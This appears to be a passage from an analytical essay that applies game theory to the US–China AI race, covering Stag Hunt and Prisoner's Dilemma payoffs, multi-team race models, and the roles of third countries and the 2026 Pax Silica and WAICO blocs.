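Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt in three steps, changing one payoff at a time. They intend the payoff numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the thresholds below, which follow from those numbers, are a rough guide.

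| Assumption | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | none |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

They lower the value of winning because a small lead may not bring domination. A country at capability level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A large lead would also be hard to keep, since rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

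After that change, racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does, and better if there is any doubt that the rival will show restraint. The last step, raising the value of cooperation to 5, would on its own have turned the original game into a Stag Hunt, with a threshold of 67 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this increase mainly by arguing that cooperation would limit the dangers of AI and might reduce the risk of war, which is again a judgement about how bad a disaster would be. They do not assess how likely such cooperation is.

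The tables also omit the danger that a rival's racing poses to a country that holds back. That country's payoff is 0 in every table, even after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing could bring catastrophe on everyone. Lowering the payoff to −1 would raise the final threshold from 33 to 50 per cent. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too.

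A commentary in Fortune (2026) also compares AI competition to a Stag Hunt, but puts more weight on what countries could gain together in policy, governance and trade. One of those gains, it argues, would be preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state. In a Stag Hunt, restraint is rational for each state only if it is sufficiently confident that the other will show restraint too.

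The two camps can therefore use almost the same model and reach opposite conclusions. In the running example, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if *c* is 1 and a Stag Hunt with a low threshold if *c* is 10. Game theory cannot settle which camp is right, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much winning is worth.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of the danger are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. This evidence shows concern, but it shows little about how governments weigh that concern against the benefits of winning, which may also look larger than they did in 2023. Two of the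 paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban that the paper argues could be rational.

### What the modellers say they leave out

Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both acknowledge that their models leave out additional players, uncertainty about a rival and differences in what the two countries believe. Both also raise the question of time, although Abraham et al. do analyse a repeated version of their game. Roussel et al. expect extra players to make a moratorium harder, and uncertainty about who is ahead to make it easier.

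Some of the other omissions are easy to add to the running example. Take the version in which *c* is 2 and the trust threshold is 80 per cent:

- **More danger from a second racer.** If a second racer added more than 1.6 to the disaster cost, neither country would want to join a race that the other had started, and restraint would be dominant.
- **A second-mover advantage.** If copying AGI were more profitable than inventing it, *B* would exceed *A* and *k* would be negative. Restraint would again be dominant. The RAND appendix suggests that this could instead produce Chicken if the slower country were also more likely to come first, but those two reversals cancel out and leave *k* positive.
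- **Different goals.** Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China about spreading AI through its economy. If coming first were worth only 4 more than coming second to China, its threshold would be 40 per cent instead of 80.
- **Different beliefs about the danger.** If one government thought that *c* was 1, it would race whatever its rival did. The other, if it knew this, would race too, even though it believed that *c* was 2. A single unconcerned government is enough to eliminate the equilibrium in which both hold back.

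Roussel and colleagues also suggest a third choice, in which a country keeps developing ASI but spends more on safety. They expect this to be rational only in a narrow range of conditions. They also note that the race in their model ends when one country succeeds, whereas in reality the losing country might go on to build its own ASI and create a further risk of catastrophe.

Neither list includes trade or any other issue that governments might link to AI in negotiations. Both include other countries only as additional competitors, not as suppliers, customers or allies that could influence the race without entering it.

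## What changes when a third actor joins the race?

If a third state, or a company that neither Washington nor Beijing directs, can also build advanced AI, its presence could make the first two states hurry, and it could cause a disaster that they had agreed to avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is older than most two-player models and lets any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

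### Many teams and one prize

The model works as follows:

- Each team has a *capability*, a random number between 0 and μ (mu).
- Each team chooses a level of *safety*, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
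- A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The *enmity*, *e*, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, a team that does this beats any fully careful team, but if μ is 10, doing so rarely changes who wins.

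The effect of an extra team depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The *n* teams are in identical positions, so they choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the cut gains the team ε*es*/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins. Each team wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. An additional team leaves the gain unchanged but reduces the expected loss, because each team is less likely to win and only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

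If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up must accept a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up won't try to overtake if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With more teams, the top two are usually closer together, and the average gap between them is μ/(*n* + 1).

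If each team knows only its own capability, its safety is that capability divided by 1 + *e*(*n* − 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the greatest risks.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to an enmity of 0.5.

| Capabilities a team knows | μ | Risk with 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
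| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| None | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

(More information usually means more danger, which is a separate result of the model.)

The jump from 0 to 33 per cent is the largest that a third team can cause when no team knows any capabilities, and it occurs when μ is exactly twice the enmity. Close to μ = 0, the risk is near 100 per cent with any number of teams, and once μ reaches three times the enmity, a race of three is as safe as a race of two. When every team knows all the capabilities, a third team always raises the risk, but by no more than about 12 percentage points.

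The effect reverses when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5, a third team lowers the risk once μ passes about 2.7, where the two-team risk is already down to about 10 per cent. At an enmity of 1, the threshold is about 5.1 and the two-team risk there is about 5 per cent, so in both cases there is little risk left to remove. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a third team lowers the risk at every μ if enmity is below one in seven, though sometimes only from 70 to 69 per cent. This is an exception to their statement that extra teams will certainly make things worse at low μ.

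Roussel and colleagues rely on this model when they predict that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. The two models measure payoffs on different scales, which can be converted using the formula enmity = *W*/(1 + *C*), where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the loss from a catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race, enmity is 0.5 when *C* is 1 and 0.09 when *C* is 10. A third team therefore adds much danger over a narrower range of μ when governments fear a worse catastrophe. The prediction is probably right for governments that fear catastrophe only moderately, and weaker for those that fear it most.

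In the model, every pair of teams has the same enmity, which is hard to accept for states. If Britain entered the race, the United States would have less reason to cut corners than if Russia did.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should merge. Another remedy is to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every competitor to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes, which has the same effect on safety in the model as lower enmity. When everyone knows everyone's capability and μ is well below *e*, enmity must fall by a quarter to offset the arrival of a third team. A pledge of 25 per cent of the prize would achieve this if competitors valued the donations as highly as winning. If they considered the donations half as bad as a disaster, the pledge would have to be 40 per cent. Bova and colleagues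 propose that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, so each new competitor could also block it.

### Developers who copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also finds that more competitors make safety harder to sustain, but for a different reason. The developers in its model belong to a large population, race in groups of *N*, and tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more instead of calculating an equilibrium.

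A race takes many rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but loses everything with probability *d*. A third type of developer starts out safe and stays safe only while everyone else in the group does.

If the prize is near and much larger than the income along the way, two thresholds matter. Developers as a whole earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if

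*d* > 1 − 1/*v*

but safe behaviour is more likely to spread than unsafe behaviour only if

*d* > 1 − 1/(*vNH*)

where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. Between the thresholds lies what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off safe but unsafe behaviour takes over.

The second formula comes from comparing safe and unsafe developers in every possible mix, with equal weight on each mix. In a group of three, a safe developer gets a third of the prize if all three are safe and nothing otherwise, because any unsafe developer finishes first. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against two safe ones, half if one other is unsafe, and a third if all three are unsafe. The unsafe developer's shares add up to 11/6. The model multiplies this total by the chance of escaping disaster, 1 − *d*, and by *v*, since payoffs are per round and an unsafe developer needs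 fewer rounds. Safety spreads if 1/3 exceeds 11/6 × *v*(1 − *d*).

With unsafe developers 50 per cent faster than safe ones, the dilemma zone grows like this:

| Developers per race | Dilemma zone (values of *d*) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% to 78% |
| 3 | 33% to 88% |
| 5 | 33% to 94% |

Extra competitors raise the level of danger at which developers adopt safety without regulation, but they don't move the lower threshold, where safety becomes worth having. Han and colleagues write that the region where developers adopt safety without regulation disappears in larger races, but their formula shows that it only shrinks. With five developers, it still covers every risk level above 94 per cent. Both thresholds stay the same if a disaster also ruins the safe developers in the group, because they had already lost the prize to the unsafe one.

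When the prize is far away, developers depend on their income from each round, and adding competitors makes safety less worthwhile for the group. If the market is worth 6 per round, precautions cost each developer 1 and nobody detects unsafe work, all-safe groups earn more than all-unsafe ones only if *d* exceeds 33 per cent with two developers, 50 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five. The threshold rises because developers share a market of fixed size, while each safe developer pays the full cost of its own precautions. This result follows from how the model divides income, so it is a weak reason to think that crowded industries need less safety.

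### The running example with three players

The running example, which uses the payoffs of Abraham and colleagues, extends to a third player. The numbers are again invented for illustration.

The country that comes first still gets 10, and the other two get 2 each. Each country has a weight of 1 if it holds back and 7/3 if it races, and its chance of coming first is its weight divided by the sum of all the countries' weights. With two players, a country that holds back while its rival races has a chance of 1/(1 + 7/3) = 0.3, the value of *x* used earlier. If any country races, all three bear the shared disaster cost, *c*.

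| Rivals that race | Chance of coming first by holding back | Chance by racing | Gain from racing, before *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 7/13 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 3/13 | 7/17 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 3/17 | 1/3 | 1.25 |

Each gain is the difference between the two chances, multiplied by 8. The top row gives the acceleration gain, *k*. Adding a third player raises it only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.64, so the game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma if *c* is below 1.64 and a Stag Hunt if *c* is above it.

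The amount of trust required is another matter. A country that holds back avoids the disaster cost only if *both* rivals hold back too. If each does so with probability *p*, independently of the other, the chance of that is *p*². Averaging the gains in the table over what the rivals might do gives 1.25 + 0.39*p*. Holding back is the better choice if

*p*²*c* > 1.25 + 0.39*p*

Solving this for the two values of *c* that produced a Stag Hunt earlier gives:

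| *c* | Trust threshold, two players | Trust needed in each rival, three players | Chance that both rivals hold back, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

This result arises because a country still needs about the same confidence that *nobody* else will race (last column), but that confidence now depends on two other governments instead of one. If *c* is 2, a government that is 85 per cent sure its only rival will hold back will also hold back. If it has two rivals and is 85 per cent sure of each, there is only a 72 per cent chance that both will hold back, so it will race.

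This result depends on the two rivals choosing independently. If they always made the same choice, perhaps because one followed the other's lead, the threshold would be 0.78 when *c* is 2 and 0.13 when *c* is 10, slightly lower than with two players. Adding players beyond the third does not always raise the threshold. With five players, it is 0.57 when *c* is 10 but stays at 0.89 when *c* is 2. More rivals mean more chances for someone to race, but they also reduce what any one country gains by racing, and when *c* is 2 these effects roughly cancel out.

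The example also depends on the assumption that any racer triggers the whole disaster cost. If only the winner's precautions counted, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a *c* of 10 would make restraint the best choice whatever the others did, with either two or three players.

### A pact of two and an outsider

Now suppose that the United States and China agree to hold back, each is certain that the other will comply, and a third country outside the pact races with probability *r*. By staying in the pact, a member gives up *k*. In return it avoids the disaster cost, but only if the outsider also holds back. With *k* fixed at its two-player value of 1.6, staying in pays only if

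(1 − *r*)*c* > *k*

The pact survives as long as the outsider's chance of racing is below 20 per cent when *c* is 2, or below 84 per cent when *c* is 10. The three-player gains give almost the same limits, 20 and 85 per cent. If the outsider is certain to race, no disaster cost is high enough to hold the pact together, because the members would suffer the disaster anyway.

This margin shrinks if the members do not fully trust each other. If each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will comply, and *c* is 2, the pact holds only if the chance that the outsider races is no more than 11 per cent.

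A pact that neither member could leave would be worthwhile over a much wider range of *r*. If the outsider holds back, each member saves *c* when both hold back instead of racing, but gives up 0.63 in expected winnings. If the outsider races, each member saves nothing and gives up 0.82. The binding pact is therefore worthwhile if (1 − *r*)(*c* − 0.63) is greater than 0.82*r*. With a *c* of 2, this holds until *r* reaches 63 per cent. When *r* is between 20 and 63 per cent, both governments would want an enforceable treaty against racing, but each would break a voluntary one. An unreliable outsider can thus recreate a Prisoner's Dilemma between two members whose pact would otherwise have been stable.

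### The most optimistic government decides

An outsider may race because it judges the danger to be smaller than the others do, even if it is neither hostile nor greedy. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people want the same thing, any one of them can take an irreversible step alone, and each makes an independent, imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. The step happens if even one of them thinks it would, so the decision falls to whoever makes the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too optimistic.

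Suppose that racing would be a mistake, and that each government independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one will race is then 19 per cent with two governments, 27 per cent with three and 65 per cent with ten. This risk does not depend on hostility between governments, so better relations alone would not remove it.

But governments rarely err independently, because they read the same research and listen to some of the same experts. If they all made the same mistake, ten of them would be no more dangerous than one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that someone about to act alone should ask why others with similar information have decided not to. A government that took this seriously would treat its rivals' restraint as evidence about the danger, unless it thought they were merely timid or secretly racing.

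### Can only two countries race?

Figures on computing power only partly support the usual defence of the two-player assumption, which is that computing power and talent are too concentrated for anyone else to compete. They show that computing power is concentrated, but not in two countries in particular. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, uses customs records to estimate national shares. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined, which is more than China's share.

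These shares count chips by location, and American companies may own many of those in third countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some race models treat companies as the players. The United States alone has several, so the two-player assumption depends on whether Washington can direct them.

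Owning chips also doesn't mean using them to train leading models. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models as of August 2026, according to a chart Dror Poleg compiled from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that middle powers lack the resources to match American and Chinese investment. Even the United Arab Emirates, which is planning one of the world's largest data centres, depends on Nvidia and OpenAI to build it.

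Several other countries make their own models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) lists Naver's HyperCLOVA X in South Korea, the Falcon models in the United Arab Emirates and the models of Canada's Cohere, which recently made a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha. But Naver designed its model for the Korean market, the Falcon models mainly serve Arabic speakers, and Cohere sells systems that companies can run privately. These efforts aim to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, not to reach AGI first. Japan may be different. Officials in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) say Chinese and Japanese models have come closer to the most dangerous American ones, and sooner, than intelligence agencies had expected.

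A small share of computing power can still be a large amount. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, a country with 2 per cent of today's capacity has as much as the whole world had a little over three years ago. It could not win a race against the leaders, but it could repeat their work a few years later. Improvements in algorithms would probably shorten that delay.

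Outsiders can also start from models that others have trained. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model, because its developer has published the numbers that define it. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones vary:

- Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability.
- On cyber capabilities alone, the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
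- Britain's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for the leading Chinese models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reports.
- CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind.

The estimates differ in both trend and size. The British figures show a narrowing gap, whereas Epoch AI's average gap was about three months in October 2025 and four since January. None of the estimates exceeds eight months.

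A lag of this size may keep a country out of the game for some parts of the payoff table but not others. Eight months is probably too long for a country that hopes to come first, and downloading a finished model does not give it the computing power to train a better one. Two players, or even one, may therefore be enough for *k*. But *c* includes misuse, and causing a disaster doesn't require being first. If models become dangerous at a certain level of capability, outsiders could have one that capable within months of the leaders. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

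The same figures suggest that an American–Chinese pact could influence *r*. The leading open-weight models in these comparisons come from Chinese companies, so most outsiders stay close to the frontier only as long as those companies keep publishing new ones. A pact that slowed training but allowed releases would leave outsiders only months behind its members. A pact that also restricted the release of new weights would let the gap grow, although people could still use the models they had already downloaded.

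## What can a third country do without racing?

Most countries will never train a frontier model, but some sell the leaders things they need, buy their products, or influence what each believes about the other. In the running example, first place is worth 10 and second place 2, a restrained country's chance of beating a racing one, *x*, is 30 per cent, and the acceleration gain, *k*, is 1.6. A third country can change these numbers or *p*, the probability each leader gives to the other's restraint.

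| Role | What changes | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | *x*, and through it *k* | Less attractive if supply depends on restraint; mixed if the supplier simply takes sides |
| Customer | The values of first and second place, and so *k* | Less attractive if customers buy from both; more attractive if they all follow the winner |
| Provocateur | *p* falls | More attractive |
| Mediator or inspector | *p* rises, if the reassurance is credible | Less attractive in a Stag Hunt |

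The shared disaster cost, *c*, stays fixed in the examples that follow.

### Suppliers

Neither leading country makes everything it needs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the United States with wafers, advanced memory and the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. According to Business Standard, Indonesia has nickel and copper, and Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres.

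Suppose the main suppliers agree to slow deliveries to any country that races, so that racing achieves less. If *x* rises to 0.4, *k* halves. If *c* is 2, the trust threshold then falls from 80 to 40 per cent. If *c* is 1, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 80 per cent.

Taking sides instead makes mutual restraint harder. Suppose the suppliers serve only the United States, which doubles its odds of coming first whatever the two countries choose. The United States then gains only 1.25 by racing against a restrained China, down from 1.6, while China gains 1.64 by racing against a restrained United States. Mutual restraint therefore requires a *c* above 1.64, slightly more than before. Roussel and colleagues' model gives a larger effect in the same direction. The cut-off gives China no reason to hold back because it applies however China behaves.

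Conditional supply is hard to arrange. American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, so a supplier may be unable to promise China deliveries in return for restraint. Threats to withhold supply can also become less effective over time. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own supply, as Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) recounts. A racing superpower would have even more reason, and more money, to do the same.

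### Customers

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told US senators in 2025 that the biggest factor in who wins the AI race is whose technology the rest of the world adopts, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025). Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that countries without frontier systems matter greatly to how advanced AI affects people's lives. If Smith is right, the US and China are competing partly for these countries' purchases.

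Suppose foreign sales make up 4 of the 10 that the winner gets. If foreign customers split their purchases equally regardless of who came first, first place would be worth 8 and second place 4. The difference would halve, and so would *k*. If they wait to see who is ahead and then buy only from the winner, *k* stays at 1.6.

Customers could go further and reward restraint. Imagine a group of buyers that splits its purchases when the two leaders behave alike, but buys only from the restrained one when the other races. All other buyers follow the winner. If *c* is 1, the game starts as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the result depends on how much of the foreign market the group controls:

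- Below about 21 per cent, it remains a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Between about 21 and 57 per cent, it is a Stag Hunt.
- Above about 57 per cent, restraint is dominant for both leaders.

These buyers would need to know who was racing, and they would sometimes have to turn down the better product.

The threat to switch suppliers also has to be believable. *Digital swing states* (Hindustan Times) argues that middle powers could make it believable by pooling their capabilities, since a group with alternatives can bargain for better terms. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) examines middle powers as "technological swing states" that can broker between the two superpowers.

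If every customer had already joined one of two closed blocs, neither leader could win the other's customers by coming first, and *k* would be lower. But while customers are still choosing, a visible lead helps attract them, so speed matters more. A campaign to make countries pick a side could therefore intensify the race at first and calm it later.

### Provocateurs

A third party can also make matters worse without supplying or buying anything. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), model two countries that each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Three numbers determine the payoffs:

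- *g* is the gain from being the only hawk.
- *l* is the loss from being the only dove.
- *t* is what it costs a country to act hawkishly. Each country knows its own *t* but not the other's.

| | Rival is dovish | Rival is hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| **Dovish** | 0 | −l |
| **Hawkish** | g − t | −t |

If *q* is the probability that the rival is hawkish, the hawkish action is better when

*t* < *g* + (*l* − *g*)*q*

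When *l* is larger than *g*, a country becomes more hawkish if it fears that its rival is a hawk. A country with *t* below *g* is always hawkish, and one with *t* above *l* is always dovish. A country with *t* between *g* and *l* does whatever it expects its rival to do, as in a Stag Hunt. The payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' model have the same structure, with *c* in place of *l* − *g*.

Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who knows country A's *t* and can send one public message before the two countries choose. A *provocateur* is an extremist who wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. Both countries know this, so it may seem odd that they would pay attention. But the message still carries information:

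1. If A's mind is made up, a provocation would only alarm B, so the provocateur stays quiet.
2. The provocateur speaks only when A is wavering, meaning that A would be dovish if left alone but hawkish if it feared B.
3. B understands this and expects A to become hawkish. B therefore becomes hawkish too, unless its *t* is above *l*.
4. A expects B's reaction and becomes hawkish, which confirms B's fear.

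Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 2, *l* is 6, and each country's *t* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Without a provocateur, each country is hawkish with probability one third, so both are dovish 44 per cent of the time and both hawkish 11 per cent. With a provocateur, a provocation occurs about 10 per cent of the time. When it does, A is certain to be hawkish, and B is hawkish with probability 60 per cent. Overall, the chance that both are dovish falls to 36 per cent, and the chance that both are hawkish rises to 18 per cent.

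Part of the damage occurs even when there is no provocation. B can then rule out a wavering A, which would have been dovish if there were no provocateur. In the example, this raises the chance that B is hawkish from 33 to 35 per cent.

Baliga and Sjöström give two cases from outside AI. Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000 helped start the Second Intifada, and militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service attacked India's parliament in 2001, while Pakistan's president was trying to suppress militant groups. In an AI version, an ally that hosts American data centres and knows that Washington is undecided might publicly urge it to accelerate. The message would lower *p* in both capitals.

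Provocation can work in the model, but it doesn't have to, because there is always another equilibrium in which both countries ignore the messages. That equilibrium can disappear, though, if leaders gain enough popularity by responding toughly. A provocateur who misjudges A can also fail, by making B hawkish while A stays dovish. The result also depends on the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with known payoffs, both countries race with or without provocation. In Chicken, a provocateur has no influence, but a known pacifist can persuade A to back down, although this makes B more hawkish.

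### Mediators and inspectors

A peacemaker has less influence than a provocateur in a Stag Hunt. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a public message from a known pacifist changes nothing when *l* is larger than *g*. The pacifist would reassure B whatever A intended, so B learns nothing from the reassurance. A mediator that only vouches for each side would have the same problem.

Messages between the two rivals can do more. In an earlier version of the model, from 2004, Baliga and Sjöström found that such messages can reduce conflict because they can reveal how much each government wants to avoid it. A mediator may therefore achieve more by arranging talks than by taking part in them. The United States and China announced a bilateral AI dialogue on September 26, 2026, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

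An inspector can offer evidence as well as words. Take the running example with a *c* of 2, in which a government needs to be 80 per cent sure of its rival, and suppose that it is only 70 per cent sure. Before either side commits itself, an inspector visits both. The inspector catches half of those preparing to race and never accuses an innocent country. After a clean report, the government's confidence rises to

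0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 82 per cent

and it holds back. An inspector that caught 42 per cent of racers would be just good enough. But one that cleared everybody to keep the peace would leave confidence at 70 per cent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, even a perfect inspector would not change the choice unless a bad report led to some penalty.

A third country with no frontier programme has an advantage as an inspector because it has less use for any secrets it sees. But it may depend on one of the leaders for chips or protection, and the other leader would then have reason to discount its reports.

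### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

States sometimes care less about how much they gain than about whether they gain more than others. International relations scholars call this a concern for *relative gains*. The ψ in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which measures how much a country minds its rival's strength, is one way to represent it.

Concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states, because one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted this as an important reason to treat relations between two states as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but argued that relative gains matter much less if the original game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and even less with more than two competitors.

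The number of states can affect whether a state accepts a deal. Suppose a state cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all other states, and it can make a deal that gives it 1 and its partner 2. In a world of two states, the deal leaves it 1 behind, so it refuses. If a third state gains nothing, the others' average gain is 1 and the first state breaks even. With five states, three of which gain nothing, the others' average is 0.5 and the first state comes out 0.5 ahead.

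Joseph Grieco, a leading realist, put more weight on the fear that a partner who gains more today will be a stronger adversary tomorrow. In a published exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), he objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that his main result, that relative gains have less effect as states are added, does not depend on the disputed assumptions.

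In AI, the importance of relative gains depends largely on which countries' gains a government worries about. If Washington puts 90 per cent of the weight on China's gains, a deal that gives the United States 1 and China 2 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 to Washington, however many other states there are. Snidal allowed that relative gains could still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central. Because two countries are so far ahead in AI, Grieco's emphasis fits relations between Washington and Beijing better, while Snidal's fits the choices of other countries.

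A pact to slow AI also differs from a deal in which the partners gain on everyone else, because it makes them lose ground to outsiders. If the United States and China each give up 2 units of capability, neither falls behind the other, but with one outsider, each falls 1 unit behind the average of the other two. Avoiding a disaster does not offset this loss if states care only about their relative position, because everyone shares the benefit. Extra states could therefore make relative gains a bigger obstacle to restraint, although not by much if the outsiders have no AI programme to catch up with.

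### The two blocs of 2026

The United States and China are both recruiting suppliers and customers. In December 2025, the United States and six other countries launched Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The EU joined on June 25, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August, the initiative had 25 signatories, according to ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington.

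China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on July 16, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None belonged to the G7 or the EU. By November there were 38 founding countries, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

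Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on June 25 and WAICO three weeks later, and in August it was still the only country known to belong to both, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. It had economic reasons to join both. Business Standard describes a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, and a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025.

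The American government objected to this kind of hedging. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race With China* (2026) reported plans to exclude countries that also joined the Chinese project. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, the State Department had drafted a letter urging the 35 signatories of a broader American statement on AI to "choose deliberately". Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send it. By October the department was saying openly that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in rival initiatives.

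Countries have still kept hedging. Indonesia's Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both groups. Humain, a Saudi company, released a platform built on a Chinese open model, although Saudi Arabia also has a deal for Nvidia's chips. Singapore was considering WAICO in October, and on November 15 it joined the United States and eight others in signing the San Francisco Declaration (text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). Kazakhstan did not sign. The signatories agreed to set up working groups on topics such as supply-chain security and reaffirmed their cooperation in protecting sensitive technology.

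In the running example's terms, Pax Silica is closest to a group of suppliers taking sides. It may strengthen the American lead, but the reported terms do not offer China better access in return for restraint. The demand for exclusivity affects customers, and for now it probably makes a lead more valuable, because so many countries have not yet committed. WAICO, as reported, has not made any benefit conditional on restraint by either leader, so neither bloc has used the tools that are most effective in the example.

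### How much leverage do middle powers have?

Whether third countries could use those tools depends partly on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes four scenarios based on two variables. The variables are the speed of progress at the frontier and the *frontier premium*, which is the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models. The scenarios are called Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

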